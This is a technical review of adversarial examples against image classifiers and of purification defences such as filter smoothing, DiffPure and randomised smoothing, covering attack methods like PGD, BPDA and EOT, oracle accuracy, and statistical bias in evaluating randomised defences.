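# Why adversarial examples need different amounts of defence, and whether iterative defences help

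## Adversarial examples and defences that clean the input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer. Most research concerns image classifiers, which assign a photograph to one of a set of classes such as "dog" or "lorry". A classifier that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel it after pixel changes that a person would not notice. One common protection, adversarial training, adds such altered images to the model's training data. Another, purification, leaves the model as it is and alters each input before classification to remove whatever an attacker may have added. Purification suits a model that its owner has already deployed or cannot afford to retrain. Most purification defences apply the same amount of cleaning to every input.

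### The size of the change and the search for it

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that is close to the original under some measure of distance but that the classifier labels incorrectly. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance from the original that the attacker is allowed. A value of ε is meaningful only if the norm, the rule for measuring that distance, is also specified.

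A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers, for red, green and blue, each between 0 and 255. Experiments on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, usually set ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a change by the largest shift in any single number. Researchers rescale the range 0–255 to 0–1, so 8/255 is a budget of 8 levels on the original scale. A pixel with a red value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range in either direction. The limit applies to each number separately, so the attacker may shift all 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image (32 × 32 pixels in three colours) at once.

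The other common norm, ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared shifts. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) point out in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* that an ℓ2 budget of 1.0 allows a change of 255 levels in one pixel or of 8 levels in 1,000 pixels. Shifting every number in a CIFAR-10 image by 8 levels gives an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 common in tests on these images.

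A classifier's clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs it classifies correctly, and its robust accuracy is the share of attacked inputs it classifies correctly. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, reported 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. A network of the same design reached 95.2% clean accuracy with ordinary training, so adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points.

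The 45.8% comes from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard gradient attack. Training a network means adjusting its weights to lower the loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. PGD holds the weights still and adjusts the pixels to raise the loss:

$$x^{i+1} = \Pi\left(x^{i} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{i}, y)\right)$$

L is the loss, θ the weights, y the true label, α the step size and Π the projection back into the budget. The attack runs as follows.

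1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient, which tells for every pixel value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss.
3. Move every value by α in the harmful direction. The sign function discards the size of the gradient, so all values move equally far.
4. Pull any value that has left the permitted range back to the nearest permitted one, and return to step 2.

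Mądry and colleagues used steps of 2 levels with a budget of 8. Suppose a pixel's original red value is 120, the attack starts at 123, and the gradient keeps pointing upwards. The value moves to 125, 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign. Their network kept 56.1% accuracy against a single large step (an older attack called FGSM), 50.0% against seven PGD steps and 45.8% against twenty.

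Robust accuracy depends on both the model and the attack used to measure it. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (Croce, Gowal and colleagues, 2022) points out that an attack that misses the worst permitted change gives only an upper bound on the true figure. Mądry and colleagues had some reason to trust their estimate. When they restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a handful of images, the final losses clustered tightly, which suggests that other gradient attacks would not do much better. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack.

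### Three ways of cleaning, and their strength

An ideal purifier would turn the attacked image back into the original, but in practice designers settle for less. Tang, Fan and Yezzi (2019), in *An Adaptive View of Adversarial Robustness from Test-time Smoothing Defense*, ask that the classifier give the cleaned image the label it gave the original, and that cleaning an unaltered image not change its label. These requirements can conflict, because processing heavy enough to erase an attack may also erase detail that the classifier needs. A defence's strength is how heavily it processes the image, and each method has its own parameter for adjusting it.

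**Filter smoothing** uses ordinary image filters. A mean filter replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it, and its strength is the width of that square. Anisotropic diffusion works in repeated passes, and its strength is the number of passes. Each pass changes the image I according to

$$\frac{\partial I}{\partial t} = \mathrm{div}\left(c\,\nabla I\right), \qquad c = e^{-(\|\nabla I\|/K)^2}$$

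which in words moves every pixel value towards those of its neighbours, quickly in flat regions and slowly across edges. The constant K sets how sharp an edge must be to escape smoothing. (Despite the name, no diffusion model takes part.) Filters can help only if the attacker's change looks like noise to begin with, and Tang and colleagues warn that more advanced attacks may not oblige.

**Diffusion purification** uses a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise a little at a time. Nie, Guo and colleagues introduced the method as DiffPure in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022). *NADD* (2026), a later defence in the same family, credits Carlini and colleagues with the same idea at about the same time. The method has since spread beyond images, and *Positive-Incentive Noise Predictor for Adversarial Purification in Speaker Verification* (2026)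 discusses versions for systems that recognise people by voice.

DiffPure has two stages. The forward process mixes the attacked image x_a with Gaussian noise up to a chosen level t*, on a scale where 0 is the untouched image and 1 is practically pure noise:

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon$$

In this formula ϵ is the random noise, not the budget, and α(t*) falls from 1 towards 0 as t* grows. The reverse process starts from the noisy image and removes the noise in small steps until it is back at level 0. Because the diffusion model learned from clean images, it tends to rebuild a clean-looking picture, and the attacker's fine adjustments are lost in the process. An ordinary classifier then labels the result.

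The strength of this defence is t*. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) uses a schedule of 1,000 steps, so t* = 0.1 means adding noise for 100 steps. The image then keeps about 95% of its contrast and gains noise with a standard deviation of roughly 41 levels, five times the usual attack budget of 8. For their main tests, Nie and colleagues chose t* = 0.075 or 0.1 on CIFAR-10, depending on the norm of the attack, and 0.15 on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

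Nie and colleagues also proved that adding noise brings the distributions of attacked and clean images steadily closer together, which explains why t* must not be too small. The theorem applies to whole populations of images and doesn't establish how much noise a particular photograph needs. Too much noise destroys the content that identifies an object, such as a dog, and the reverse process may then produce a convincing picture of something else. Accuracy falls well before that extreme. On CIFAR-10, raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered DiffPure's clean accuracy from 91.03% to 89.02%.

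**Randomised smoothing** classifies many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise added, and returns the class with the most votes. The strength of the defence is σ, the standard deviation of the noise. The method is not strictly purification, because it never removes the noise or produces a cleaned image, but it relies on the same hope that large random changes will drown out a small deliberate one. The underlying classifier must handle noisy images well for the vote to be correct. The method provides a provable guarantee that the winning class cannot change within a certain distance of the input.

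### Repeating a step and choosing a strength

In the literature, "adaptive" describes two different properties of a defence. Croce and colleagues apply it to defences that alter the input or the model at test time, typically through an iterative procedure. Tang and colleagues apply it to defences that adjust the amount of smoothing to each image. In this report, an iterative defence is one that repeats a purification step. A per-input defence uses a rule, called its selector, to choose a strength for each input, whereas a fixed defence uses one strength for every input. A defence can be iterative, per-input, both or neither.

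| | Same strength for every input | Strength chosen per input |
|---|---|---|
| **One purification step** | DiffPure with a set t* | SSNI, which sets t* from a measurement of the image |
| **Repeated steps** | Anisotropic diffusion with the same number of passes for every image | Anisotropic diffusion that stops at a different pass for each image |

*Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) introduces SSNI, which uses a pretrained network to estimate how far an image lies from the clean data. It then adds less noise to images that appear clean and more to those that appear tampered with. It can leave the rest of a method such as DiffPure unchanged. Nobody had built the defence in the bottom right-hand cell when Tang and colleagues wrote about it. They simulated it by checking the result of each number of passes against the true label, which a real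 defence does not have, and left the design of a stopping rule to later work.

DiffPure is in the top row because it purifies each input in one round. Its reverse process at t* = 0.1 takes about 100 small denoising steps, but together they remove a single dose of noise. An iterative version runs the whole round again on its own output. *Guided Diffusion Model for Adversarial Purification* (2022) does this so that a later round can remove what survived an earlier one, and Lee and Kim purify in several rounds with noise levels set in advance. Randomised smoothing belongs with DiffPure in the top left-hand cell. It classifies many noisy copies but makes each one from the original input, and Cohen and colleagues use the same σ for all inputs.

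If a defence that works in steps and stops at a different point for each image beats a single fixed pass, the gain might come from the repetition or from the choice of stopping point. It might also come only from a greater average strength, which a fixed defence could match with a stronger setting.

### What the attacker knows

The simplest test of a defence runs PGD or a similar attack on the undefended classifier and then passes the resulting images through the defended system. This represents an attacker who does not know about the defence. Nie and colleagues ran such a test on CIFAR-10 with AutoAttack, a standard bundle of attacks that includes variants of PGD. The undefended classifier's accuracy fell to 0%, but with DiffPure in front of the same classifier it stayed at 89.58%, almost the same as on unaltered images. Tang and colleagues also attacked the undefended classifier.

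Results of this kind are a weak reason to trust a defence, because the attacker optimised the images against a different system from the one that classified them. Researchers treat the white-box setting as the serious threat model. Athalye and colleagues define it as one in which the attacker has full access to the classifier and the defence, except for the random numbers the defence will draw at test time. For a per-input defence, that access includes the selector. An adaptive attack uses this knowledge to raise the loss of the whole chain, including the cleaning step. The difference can be large, and Lee and Kim brought DiffPure down to 46.84% at the same budget.

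PGD needs a gradient through every part of that chain, and purification interferes with this, either deliberately or accidentally. Some cleaning operations have no useful gradient. Others use fresh noise on every run, so the gradient's direction changes each time. Athalye and colleagues describe two techniques for dealing with these obstacles.

*Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA)* runs the defence normally to get the classifier's output, but replaces the step that is hard to differentiate with a smooth approximation when it computes the gradient. The usual approximation treats the cleaned image as equal to the input, which is roughly true of any purifier that preserves the picture. The resulting gradient is inexact but good enough to guide an attack over many iterations.

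*Expectation over Transformation (EOT)* runs a randomised defence several times on the same image and averages the gradients. The average points towards changes that work regardless of the noise the defence draws. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs per step when they attacked DiffPure.

Athalye and colleagues used these tools to re-examine nine defences that the ICLR machine-learning conference accepted in 2018. Seven had seemed robust because their gradients were unusable, and six of those seven failed completely.

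Per-input and iterative defences give an attacker more to exploit but also more to get through. A per-input defence sets the cleaning strength based on the input, so an attacker might shape the input to get too little cleaning. An iterative defence adds steps that the attacker's gradient must pass through, which can make the model harder to attack or merely make the defence look strong because the attack used to test it is weak. But if images need different amounts of cleaning, as Tang and colleagues' measurements on ImageNet indicate, a fixed strength will be too gentle for some and too rough for others. This leaves the question of whether choosing the strength per input, or cleaning in steps, makes a model safer.

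## Measuring how much purification each input needs

A defence that sets its strength for each input can beat a fixed one only if no single strength suits nearly all inputs. Researchers can test this by cleaning the same attacked images at many strengths and recording which strengths give the right label. It is easy to read too much into the results, particularly when the defence involves random noise.

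### Working range, required strength and oracle accuracy

The measurement has three steps.

1. Take inputs that the undefended classifier labels correctly, and attack each one.
2. Clean every attacked input at each of a series of strengths, starting from zero (no cleaning).
3. Classify every cleaned copy and record whether the label is right.

An input's working range is the set of purification strengths that give it the right label, and its required strength is the lowest strength in that range. The table below shows invented results for five attacked inputs at six strengths.

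| Attacked input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Required strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 |
| B | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✗ | 2 |
| C | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✓ | ✓ | 4 |
| D | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✓ | ✗ | ✗ | 1 |
| E | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | ✗ | none |
| **Share correct** | 0% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 20% | |

A fixed defence does best at strength 3, where it gets three of the five inputs right (60%). Oracle accuracy is the score of an imaginary defence that uses the true labels to pick the best strength for each input. Here it is 80%, because four of the five rows contain at least one tick. Input E has an empty working range, so the defence gets it wrong at every strength.

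In symbols, let c_i(s) be 1 if input i gets the right label at strength s, and 0 otherwise. For n inputs,

$$A_{\text{fixed}} = \max_s \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i(s), \qquad A_{\text{oracle}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_s c_i(s)$$

The oracle can never score below the best fixed defence, because it could use that defence's strength on every input. Some gap between the two is therefore expected, and only its size is informative.

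Different required strengths alone don't justify a per-input defence. Inputs A, B and D have required strengths of 1, 2 and 1, yet strength 3 works for all of them. If cleaning never did any harm, a fixed defence could use the highest required strength in the collection. But some inputs stop working at strengths too low for others. Input A fails at strength 4 and above, and input C fails below 4, so no single setting handles both.

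The score also depends heavily on the selector. Ten of the table's thirty cells contain a tick, so a selector that picked strengths at random would score 33% on average, well below the fixed defence.

The same method works for any defence with an adjustable strength, including the noise size σ in randomised smoothing. *Online Adversarial Purification based on Self-Supervision* (2021) reports an oracle of this kind for a purifier that adjusts the pixels by gradient steps.

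### The measurements on ImageNet

Tang and colleagues measured this on a large scale using image filters. They took the ImageNet validation set, which has 50,000 photographs in 1,000 classes, and kept the 39,156 that ResNet-152, a widely used 152-layer classifier, labelled correctly. Their main attack was PGD with 20 steps and a limit on pixel changes of either 0.01 or 0.05 of the full range, which is about 2.5 or 13 levels out of 255. They chose PGD because it is strong and still works after pixel values are rounded.

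They tried seven filters. Besides the mean filter and anisotropic diffusion, these included the median and Gaussian filters and three less familiar ones:

- The bilateral filter averages neighbouring pixels but gives little weight to those of a very different colour.
- Non-local means averages pixels whose surroundings look alike, wherever they lie in the image.
- Modified curvature motion treats the colour image as a surface and smooths it in repeated passes.

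For each filter, the researchers tuned one parameter at a time until accuracy over all the attacked images peaked. The mean filter, the bilateral filter, anisotropic diffusion and modified curvature motion did best, and accuracy was 20 to 30% lower with the other three. Filters that preserve edges had no consistent advantage over plain averaging. Tang and colleagues suggest that these filters also preserve structure in the attacker's noise when that noise is strong.

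With all four of the better filters, accuracy on attacked images rose with filter strength and then fell. Limited working ranges would produce this curve, because more images would enter their working range than leave it before the peak, and more would leave than enter after it. Tang and colleagues suggest a geometric picture in which smoothing brings the image back by a detour instead of retracing the attack's path, and so can overshoot. They present it as a simplified illustration and did not test it.

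Diffusion purification behaves similarly. *DiffAttack* (2023) reports that on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, a moderate amount of added noise gives the best robust accuracy, while clean accuracy falls steadily as the noise increases. But its attack computes gradients through the purifier, which is easier when less noise is added because the diffusion process is shorter. Where robust accuracy rises with noise, the increase therefore reflects both better cleaning and a harder attack. Tang and colleagues generated their attacked images before any smoothing, so their curves reflect the cleaning alone.

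They also varied the attack, raising the number of PGD steps from 1 to 100 while holding each filter at its best setting. Accuracy without a filter fell and then settled at a low level, but with a filter it fell at first and then recovered as the steps increased. To save computation, they switched to a subset of 5,000 images at 50 steps, which left a visible bump in the curves, so accuracies on either side of that point are not strictly comparable. One plausible reason for the recovery is that PGD was raising the loss of the undefended classifier, an objective that doesn't favour changes that survive smoothing. Whatever the cause, the filter strength an image needs depends on details of the attack as minor as the number of steps.

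Tang and colleagues counted how many passes of anisotropic diffusion each attacked image needed before ResNet-152 labelled it correctly, and plotted a histogram of these minimum counts for each budget. They stopped after 30 passes and classed any image that was still mislabelled as undefendable. The number of passes needed varied between images, and the gap between fixed and oracle accuracy was substantial.

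| Budget ε | Same number of passes for all images | Oracle, up to 30 passes | Gain in percentage points | Never right within 30 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 72.2% | 83.6% | 11.4 | 16.4% |
| 0.05 | 55.5% | 70.1% | 14.6 | 29.9% |

At the smaller budget, the gain amounts to about 4,460 of the 39,156 images. Roughly 6,420 others had an empty working range up to 30 passes. Most of the fixed defence's errors (59% at the smaller budget and 67% at the larger one) could not have been corrected by any stopping point in that range, so choosing the number of passes per image addresses a large minority of them.

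Two features of the experiment affect the size of the gain, in opposite directions. The researchers tuned the parameters one at a time, so they may have missed a better combination, and a stronger fixed baseline would shrink the gain. But the figures cover only attacked images. All the photographs were correctly classified before they were attacked, so the clean versions need no passes. In a mix of clean and attacked photographs, a fixed defence would smooth the clean ones too and spoil some of them, whereas the oracle would leave them unchanged.

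### Differences between classes, and test sets that favour one filter

The outcome also varied greatly by class. With anisotropic diffusion and the smaller budget, accuracy was below 20% in the worst class and almost 100% in the best. Chance alone cannot account for this, because a class had 39 images on average, and random variation in a sample of that size would move its accuracy by about 7 points either way around the overall 72%. In the dissertation *Modeling Natural-Image Spaces for Single-Label Image Classification & Photo-Realistic Style Transfer*, Fan (2020), one of the three researchers, looked for a property of the classes that would predict the differences. Neither the classifier's confidence on unattacked images nor the probability it gave the true class after the attack predicted them.

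If results depend so heavily on the images, the choice of images can largely determine the result. Tang and colleagues demonstrated this deliberately by selecting a subset of images to suit each filter. They took the attacked images that ResNet-152 labelled correctly after smoothing with that filter, sorted them by the classifier's confidence, and kept more than 20,000 of those with the highest confidence. Each filter therefore scores 100% on its own subset, and the results for the smaller budget show that the other filters do worse on it.

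| Subset chosen to suit | Anisotropic diffusion | Bilateral filter | Mean filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anisotropic diffusion | 100% | 88.51% | 93.79% |
| Bilateral filter | 92.79% | 100% | 93.81% |
| Mean filter | 93.62% | 89.31% | 100% |

A fixed number of passes gets about 28,300 of the 39,156 images right, which is more than enough to pick a "perfect" test set of 20,000. Any of the three filters can be the clear winner on a test set larger than many published ones. The off-diagonal numbers also show that the filters fail on different images. The bilateral filter gets more than one in ten of the images that anisotropic diffusion rescues most confidently wrong.

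If a defence's true accuracy is 72.2%, a random sample would not give 100%. Measured accuracy will usually be within 3 points of the true figure on a random test set of 1,000 images, and within 9 points on one of 100. With a small test set, a 5-point gap between two defences may be luck, and a researcher who tries several samples can report the most favourable one. A researcher can also skew the result unintentionally by testing on ten convenient classes out of 1,000, which may give a figure far from the overall average because accuracy varies widely between classes.

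Fan concludes that results from small or private test sets deserve suspicion, and calls for more detailed evaluation on larger collections. For a comparison of fixed and per-input defences, this means running both on the same published list of images, which the researcher chooses before seeing any results. The oracle gain also depends on the mix of images, and would vanish if all their working ranges overlapped.

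### How much of the gain a real defence could reach

The oracle figures of 83.6% and 70.1% are upper bounds, as Tang and colleagues say. They did not build a real selector, which would have to choose when to stop without the true labels. At the smaller budget, such a selector might correct up to 4,460 images that the fixed defence gets wrong, but it could also cause errors on any of the 28,300 that the fixed defence gets right. If it chose a bad stopping point for 16% of those 28,300, the new errors would cancel the gain from correcting all 4,460.

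The oracle counts the defence as successful on an image if the label is right after any one of up to 30 passes. Anisotropic diffusion is deterministic, so an image always gets the same label after the same number of passes, but a success can still be accidental in a looser sense. As smoothing blurs a photograph, the predicted label may switch between a few similar classes and be right for only a pass or two, as with input D in the invented table. The histograms record only the lowest successful number of passes, so they don't distinguish a correct label that lasted twenty passes from one that lasted a single pass.

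Two checks that need little compute would help here. A researcher could require the right label to hold for several consecutive passes and see how much of the gain remains. They could also smooth the roughly 10,800 validation photographs that ResNet-152 gets wrong without any attack, which contain no adversarial change to remove. If many of these receive the right label at some point within 30 passes, part of the oracle's gain comes from the number of attempts rather than from removing attacks. Tang and colleagues report neither check.

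A more serious limitation is that their PGD attack did not account for the filter. *Adversarial purification with Score-based generative models* (2021) shows how much this can matter in a defence that adds noise to the input and then removes it. It varied the noise from σ = 0.05 to 0.4 on CIFAR-10 under two attacks. Robust accuracy peaked at a much lower noise level against PGD on the classifier alone than against an attack that used BPDA and EOT to account for the purifier.

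The required strength therefore depends on the image, the classifier and the attack. A histogram of required strengths for images made against an undefended classifier doesn't apply when the attacker knows the defence. Against such an attacker, the required strengths may be higher, and the working ranges may be narrower and more often empty. The gain from choosing a strength for each image could then grow or shrink, and we can't tell which from the ImageNet figures.

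### Chance in defences that use random noise

Filters give the same result each time, but diffusion purification draws fresh noise on every run. A tick in the grid may then record nothing more than a lucky draw. Suppose a purifier gives the right label with probability p for every image and at every strength, so that strength makes no difference whatever. A researcher tries k strengths once each and counts an image as defended if any of the attempts succeeds. The expected "oracle accuracy" is

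$$1 - (1 - p)^k$$

With p = 0.5 and k = 5, this comes to 1 − 1/32, or about 97%. Every fixed strength scores about 50%, so the experiment seems to show that choosing the strength per image would almost double accuracy, even though no image differs from any other. The histogram would also look plausible, because half of the images would appear to need the lowest strength, a quarter the next, an eighth the one after that, and so on. A purifier that succeeds one time in ten would reach 96% with 30 attempts.

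The inflation depends on how many images are borderline. A different purifier might always succeed on half of the images and always fail on the rest. Its average accuracy would also be 50%, but taking the best of five attempts would still give 50%, because repeating an attempt changes nothing. To work out how much of an oracle gain is luck, the researcher therefore needs the probability of success for each image, not just the average accuracy.

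The main motivating example in *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* is a picture of a dog that comes out as "frog" when DiffPure adds noise for 100 steps and as "dog" when it adds noise for 60. The paper presents this as evidence that the best number of steps, t*, differs between images. But it shows only one purified picture at each noise level, and a second draw at 100 steps might have come out as "dog". The claim may well be true, since too much noise does destroy detail, but establishing it for a given image requires repeated draws.

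The same problem arises when researchers compare algorithms. In *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown studied programs that solve logical satisfiability problems, many of which make random choices as they search. Competitions commonly report the performance of a "virtual best solver", which is calculated by running every program once on each problem and keeping the fastest time. If the collection were 20 copies of the same program, with running times that follow an exponential distribution averaging 700 seconds, the fastest of the 20 would average 35 seconds, even though choosing one copy over another would not reduce the expected running time.

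The bias was also considerable with real programs. Cameron and colleagues ran 21 randomised solvers 50 times each on 50 problems and scored them by average running time, with a heavy penalty for failing to finish. The best single solver averaged 21,350 seconds and the conventional virtual best 5,961. When they instead chose, for each problem, the solver with the best average over its 50 runs, the figure was 8,367 seconds. So about 15% of the apparent advantage of choosing per problem was luck. The bias grew with the number of solvers and shrank as they averaged over more runs. The proportion could be quite different for purifiers, but the example shows that luck and a real advantage can coexist, and that repeated runs can separate them.

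Chance can also work against the defender. *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators* (Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who submits the same image N times and needs only one wrong answer. A defence that is right with probability p on each attempt survives all of them with probability p^N. A purifier with an ordinary accuracy of 50% therefore scores 3% over five attempts, but it would score 97% on the same images if one right answer were enough.

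Fixing the random numbers, so that the defence adds the same noise each time, makes the results repeatable, but each cell of the grid still depends on a single random draw. Fixing the noise can also change the defence being tested. When Lucas and colleagues made DiffPure reuse a single noise pattern, its accuracy under a PGD attack was 67%, compared with 88% for the original version.

A sounder procedure estimates probabilities and keeps the choice of strength separate from the scoring.

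1. Run the defence many times, with fresh noise, on every attacked image at every strength.
2. Split the runs for each image and strength into two halves.
3. On the first half, find the strength with the highest success rate for each image, and the single strength with the highest average over all images.
4. On the second half, which played no part in the choice, compare the success rates of the per-image strengths with that of the single strength.

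The split matters because averaging alone leaves some bias. Suppose the earlier purifier, with p = 0.5 everywhere, runs 20 times at each of five strengths. The best-looking strength for an image will show a success rate of about 63% by luck, but on new draws it will succeed 50% of the time, like every other strength. If an image instead comes out right in 18 of 20 runs at one strength and 3 of 20 at another, the difference is too large to be luck, and the advantage will reappear in the second half.

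For a random defence, oracle accuracy should mean each image's highest success probability at any strength, averaged over all images. The share of images classified correctly at least once is larger. Cameron and colleagues add a confidence interval by bootstrapping. They resample their set of problems with replacement thousands of times and measure how much the result varies, and the same method works for images.

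Repeating a deterministic filter gives the same result, so the researcher can instead repeat the attack, starting PGD from a different random point each time, and check whether the filter strength a photograph needs stays roughly the same. If it varies widely between attacks, a selector cannot learn it from the photograph and must infer it from the attacker's change. Tang and colleagues compared budgets and step counts but did not report repeating the attack from different starting points.

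This takes a lot of computation. A test with 500 images, ten noise levels and 20 runs requires 100,000 purifications, not counting the computation for the attacks. But it needs no new training, and a few hundred images are enough to detect a real gap of ten points.

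## Why some inputs need more purification than others

An input's working range is the range of purification strengths that weaken the attacker's change enough that it no longer affects the classifier, without adding so much noise or blur that the classifier can't recognise the object. Choosing the strength per input helps only where the ranges of different inputs do not overlap, so it matters which causes change the minimum strength and which change the maximum.

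### How much of the attack the noise hides

For diffusion purification, the effect of noise on an attack can be calculated exactly. Let x be the clean image, δ the attacker's change, and ᾱ_t the α(t*) of DiffPure's formula, with t counted in steps. After t steps, the clean image has become a Gaussian cloud centred on √ᾱ_t x, and the attacked image a cloud centred on √ᾱ_t (x + δ). Both clouds have the standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ_t) in every pixel value. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how easily an observer could tell which of two distributions a sample came from, and is zero if they are identical. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width it is the squared distance between the centres divided by twice the variance:

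$$D_t = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\,\|\delta\|^2}{2\,(1-\bar\alpha_t)}$$

Diffusion models usually rescale pixel values to the range −1 to 1, which doubles a CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 to 16/255, or about 0.063. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full amount, ‖δ‖² is about 12.09. *MANI-Pure* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual linear schedule, in which the variance added at each step rises from 0.0001 to 0.02 over 1,000 steps. This gives ᾱ_60 ≈ 0.960 and ᾱ_100 ≈ 0.897.

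Real attacks change images by less than this maximum. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, measured the ℓ2 size of PGD changes on CIFAR-10 at this budget. The averages were between 1.08 and 1.15 on the 0–1 scale, while the maximum is 1.74. The table gives the divergence for both cases in nats, the natural-logarithm unit.

| Steps of noise | Contrast kept | Noise (levels out of 255) | Divergence, largest possible change | Divergence, measured PGD changes |
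|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 98% | 26 | 143.5 | 55–63 |
| 100 | 95% | 41 | 52.7 | 20–23 |
| 320 | 59% | 103 | 3.2 | 1.2–1.4 |

These divergences are large enough that, at 100 steps, an observer with both the clean and the attacked image could almost always tell which one a noisy copy came from. The observer would be wrong less than once in a million tries for the largest change, and less than once in a thousand for the measured ones. For the largest change, raising the error rate to one in ten takes about 320 steps, far more than DiffPure uses. So the noise at DiffPure's usual setting leaves a trace of the attack that the denoising step could in principle preserve, and the defence works only to the extent that the denoising step removes it.

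This is consistent with Nie and colleagues' theorem that noise brings clean and attacked images together, because the theorem compares whole populations. The divergence between two populations is at most the average divergence between matched pairs, and may be much smaller.

At a given noise level, the divergence depends only on the ℓ2 size of δ, not on the image x. Doubling δ quadruples the divergence. If the budget is halved to 4/255, the divergence for the largest allowed change falls to 52.7 nats after about 49 steps instead of 100. Two attacks with the same ℓ∞ budget may therefore need different purification strengths because one changes more pixels by the full amount. If two attacks have the same ℓ2 size and still need different strengths, the difference must come from the image's content, the denoising step or the classifier's margin, which is the distance from the image to the nearest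 point where the label changes.

Experiments confirm the effect of size, at least for image filters. In ImageNet measurements by Tang and colleagues, nearly twice as many photographs could not be corrected within 30 passes at the larger budget. But size was not the only influence. At a fixed budget, accuracy after filtering recovered as PGD took more steps, and there is no obvious reason why extra steps would make the change to the image smaller.

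### How much noise the content survives

The same formula describes the upper end if δ is instead the difference between the image and a plausible image of another class. Once noise makes the two images hard to tell apart, the reverse process may rebuild the wrong one. *NADD* calls this purification error and illustrates it with one-dimensional data clustered at 1 and −1. Noise pushes a point that starts at 1 past the middle, and the reverse process then takes it to −1.

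In this example, a deterministic reverse process takes the noisy point to the cluster on its side of zero, so the error rate is the chance that noise with standard deviation √(1 − ᾱ_t) pushes a signal of size √ᾱ_t across zero. With the linear schedule, this is 0.2% after 100 steps, 8% after 200 and 21% after 300. If the clusters were half as far apart, it would be 7% after 100 steps. The upper end of the range should therefore be lower for an image with a close lookalike in another class.

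*A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data* (2024) added noise to unattacked ImageNet images, removed it with a diffusion model and averaged the results over about 100,000 samples. The class changed suddenly at an intermediate noise level, while some low-level features of the original image survived. Even without an attack, there is therefore a limit to how much noise can be added before the class is lost, and on average it is fairly sharp. The averages do not show how much this limit varies between photographs.

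Differences in texture and fine detail are a likely source of this variation. If small markings distinguish two breeds of dog, light noise could hide them, whereas the outline of a lorry should survive much more noise. *TARO* (2026), a purifier that combines several noise levels, rests on the related premise that denoising from high noise recovers broad structure and is less sensitive to the attack, while denoising from low noise keeps the detail that identifies the particular image. This premise motivates the design but is not a measurement of how much noise a textured image tolerates. The wide spread between ImageNet classes under filter smoothing would fit the idea, but Fan looked for a property that predicts the spread and found none, so the role of texture remains a conjecture.

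Nie and colleagues also have a theorem about the upper end. With probability at least 1 − p, the distance between the purified image x̂ and the clean one is at most

$$\|\hat{x}-x\| \;\le\; \|\delta\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_p + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s$$

where γ(t*) grows with the amount of noise, C_p depends on the number of pixels and on p, and C_s limits the size of the diffusion model's corrections. More noise loosens the bound, which fits the intuition that too much of it harms the picture. But the bound is tightest at t* = 0, where the defence does nothing, so it cannot locate a required strength. It is also very loose. For CIFAR-10 at t* = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the middle term alone comes to about 27 on the −1 to 1 scale, while the attack itself measures at most 3.5. Apart from ‖δ‖, nothing in it differs between images.

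### What the denoising step does to the attack

Liu and Wei found that purification moved attacked CIFAR-10 images further from the originals, which contradicts the natural explanation that it works by moving them back. With DDPM, the standard random sampler, the average ℓ2 distance from the clean image grew from 1.08 before purification to 3.64 after. Visual similarity, on a scale where 1 means identical, fell from 0.965 to 0.796. Distances also grew with other samplers and attacks, and on ImageNet.

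The purifier's randomness affects its output more than the attack does. Liu and Wei purified a small ball of images around one photograph, with a radius of 1.0. The outputs spread over a radius of 3.28 when each image got fresh noise, but only 0.24 when all of them got the same noise. Each draw of noise therefore moves the whole ball to a new place, which they call the anchor point, and shrinks it around that point. Measured from the anchor point, the attack loses most of its size, even though the image ends up further from the original.

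Liu and Wei then measured how much protection the squeezing provides by itself. In this test, the attacker optimised the image against the exact noise that the defence would use, which an ordinary white-box attacker cannot see. DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps was 71.9% under PGD with fresh noise and 23.7% with known noise. On ImageNet, it fell from 63.7% to 29.5% under a BPDA attack. Liu and Wei attribute the difference to ordinary attacks being aimed at the wrong draw. Changes optimised for two different draws had a correlation of only 0.08, and averaging gradients with EOT raised it only to 0.17.

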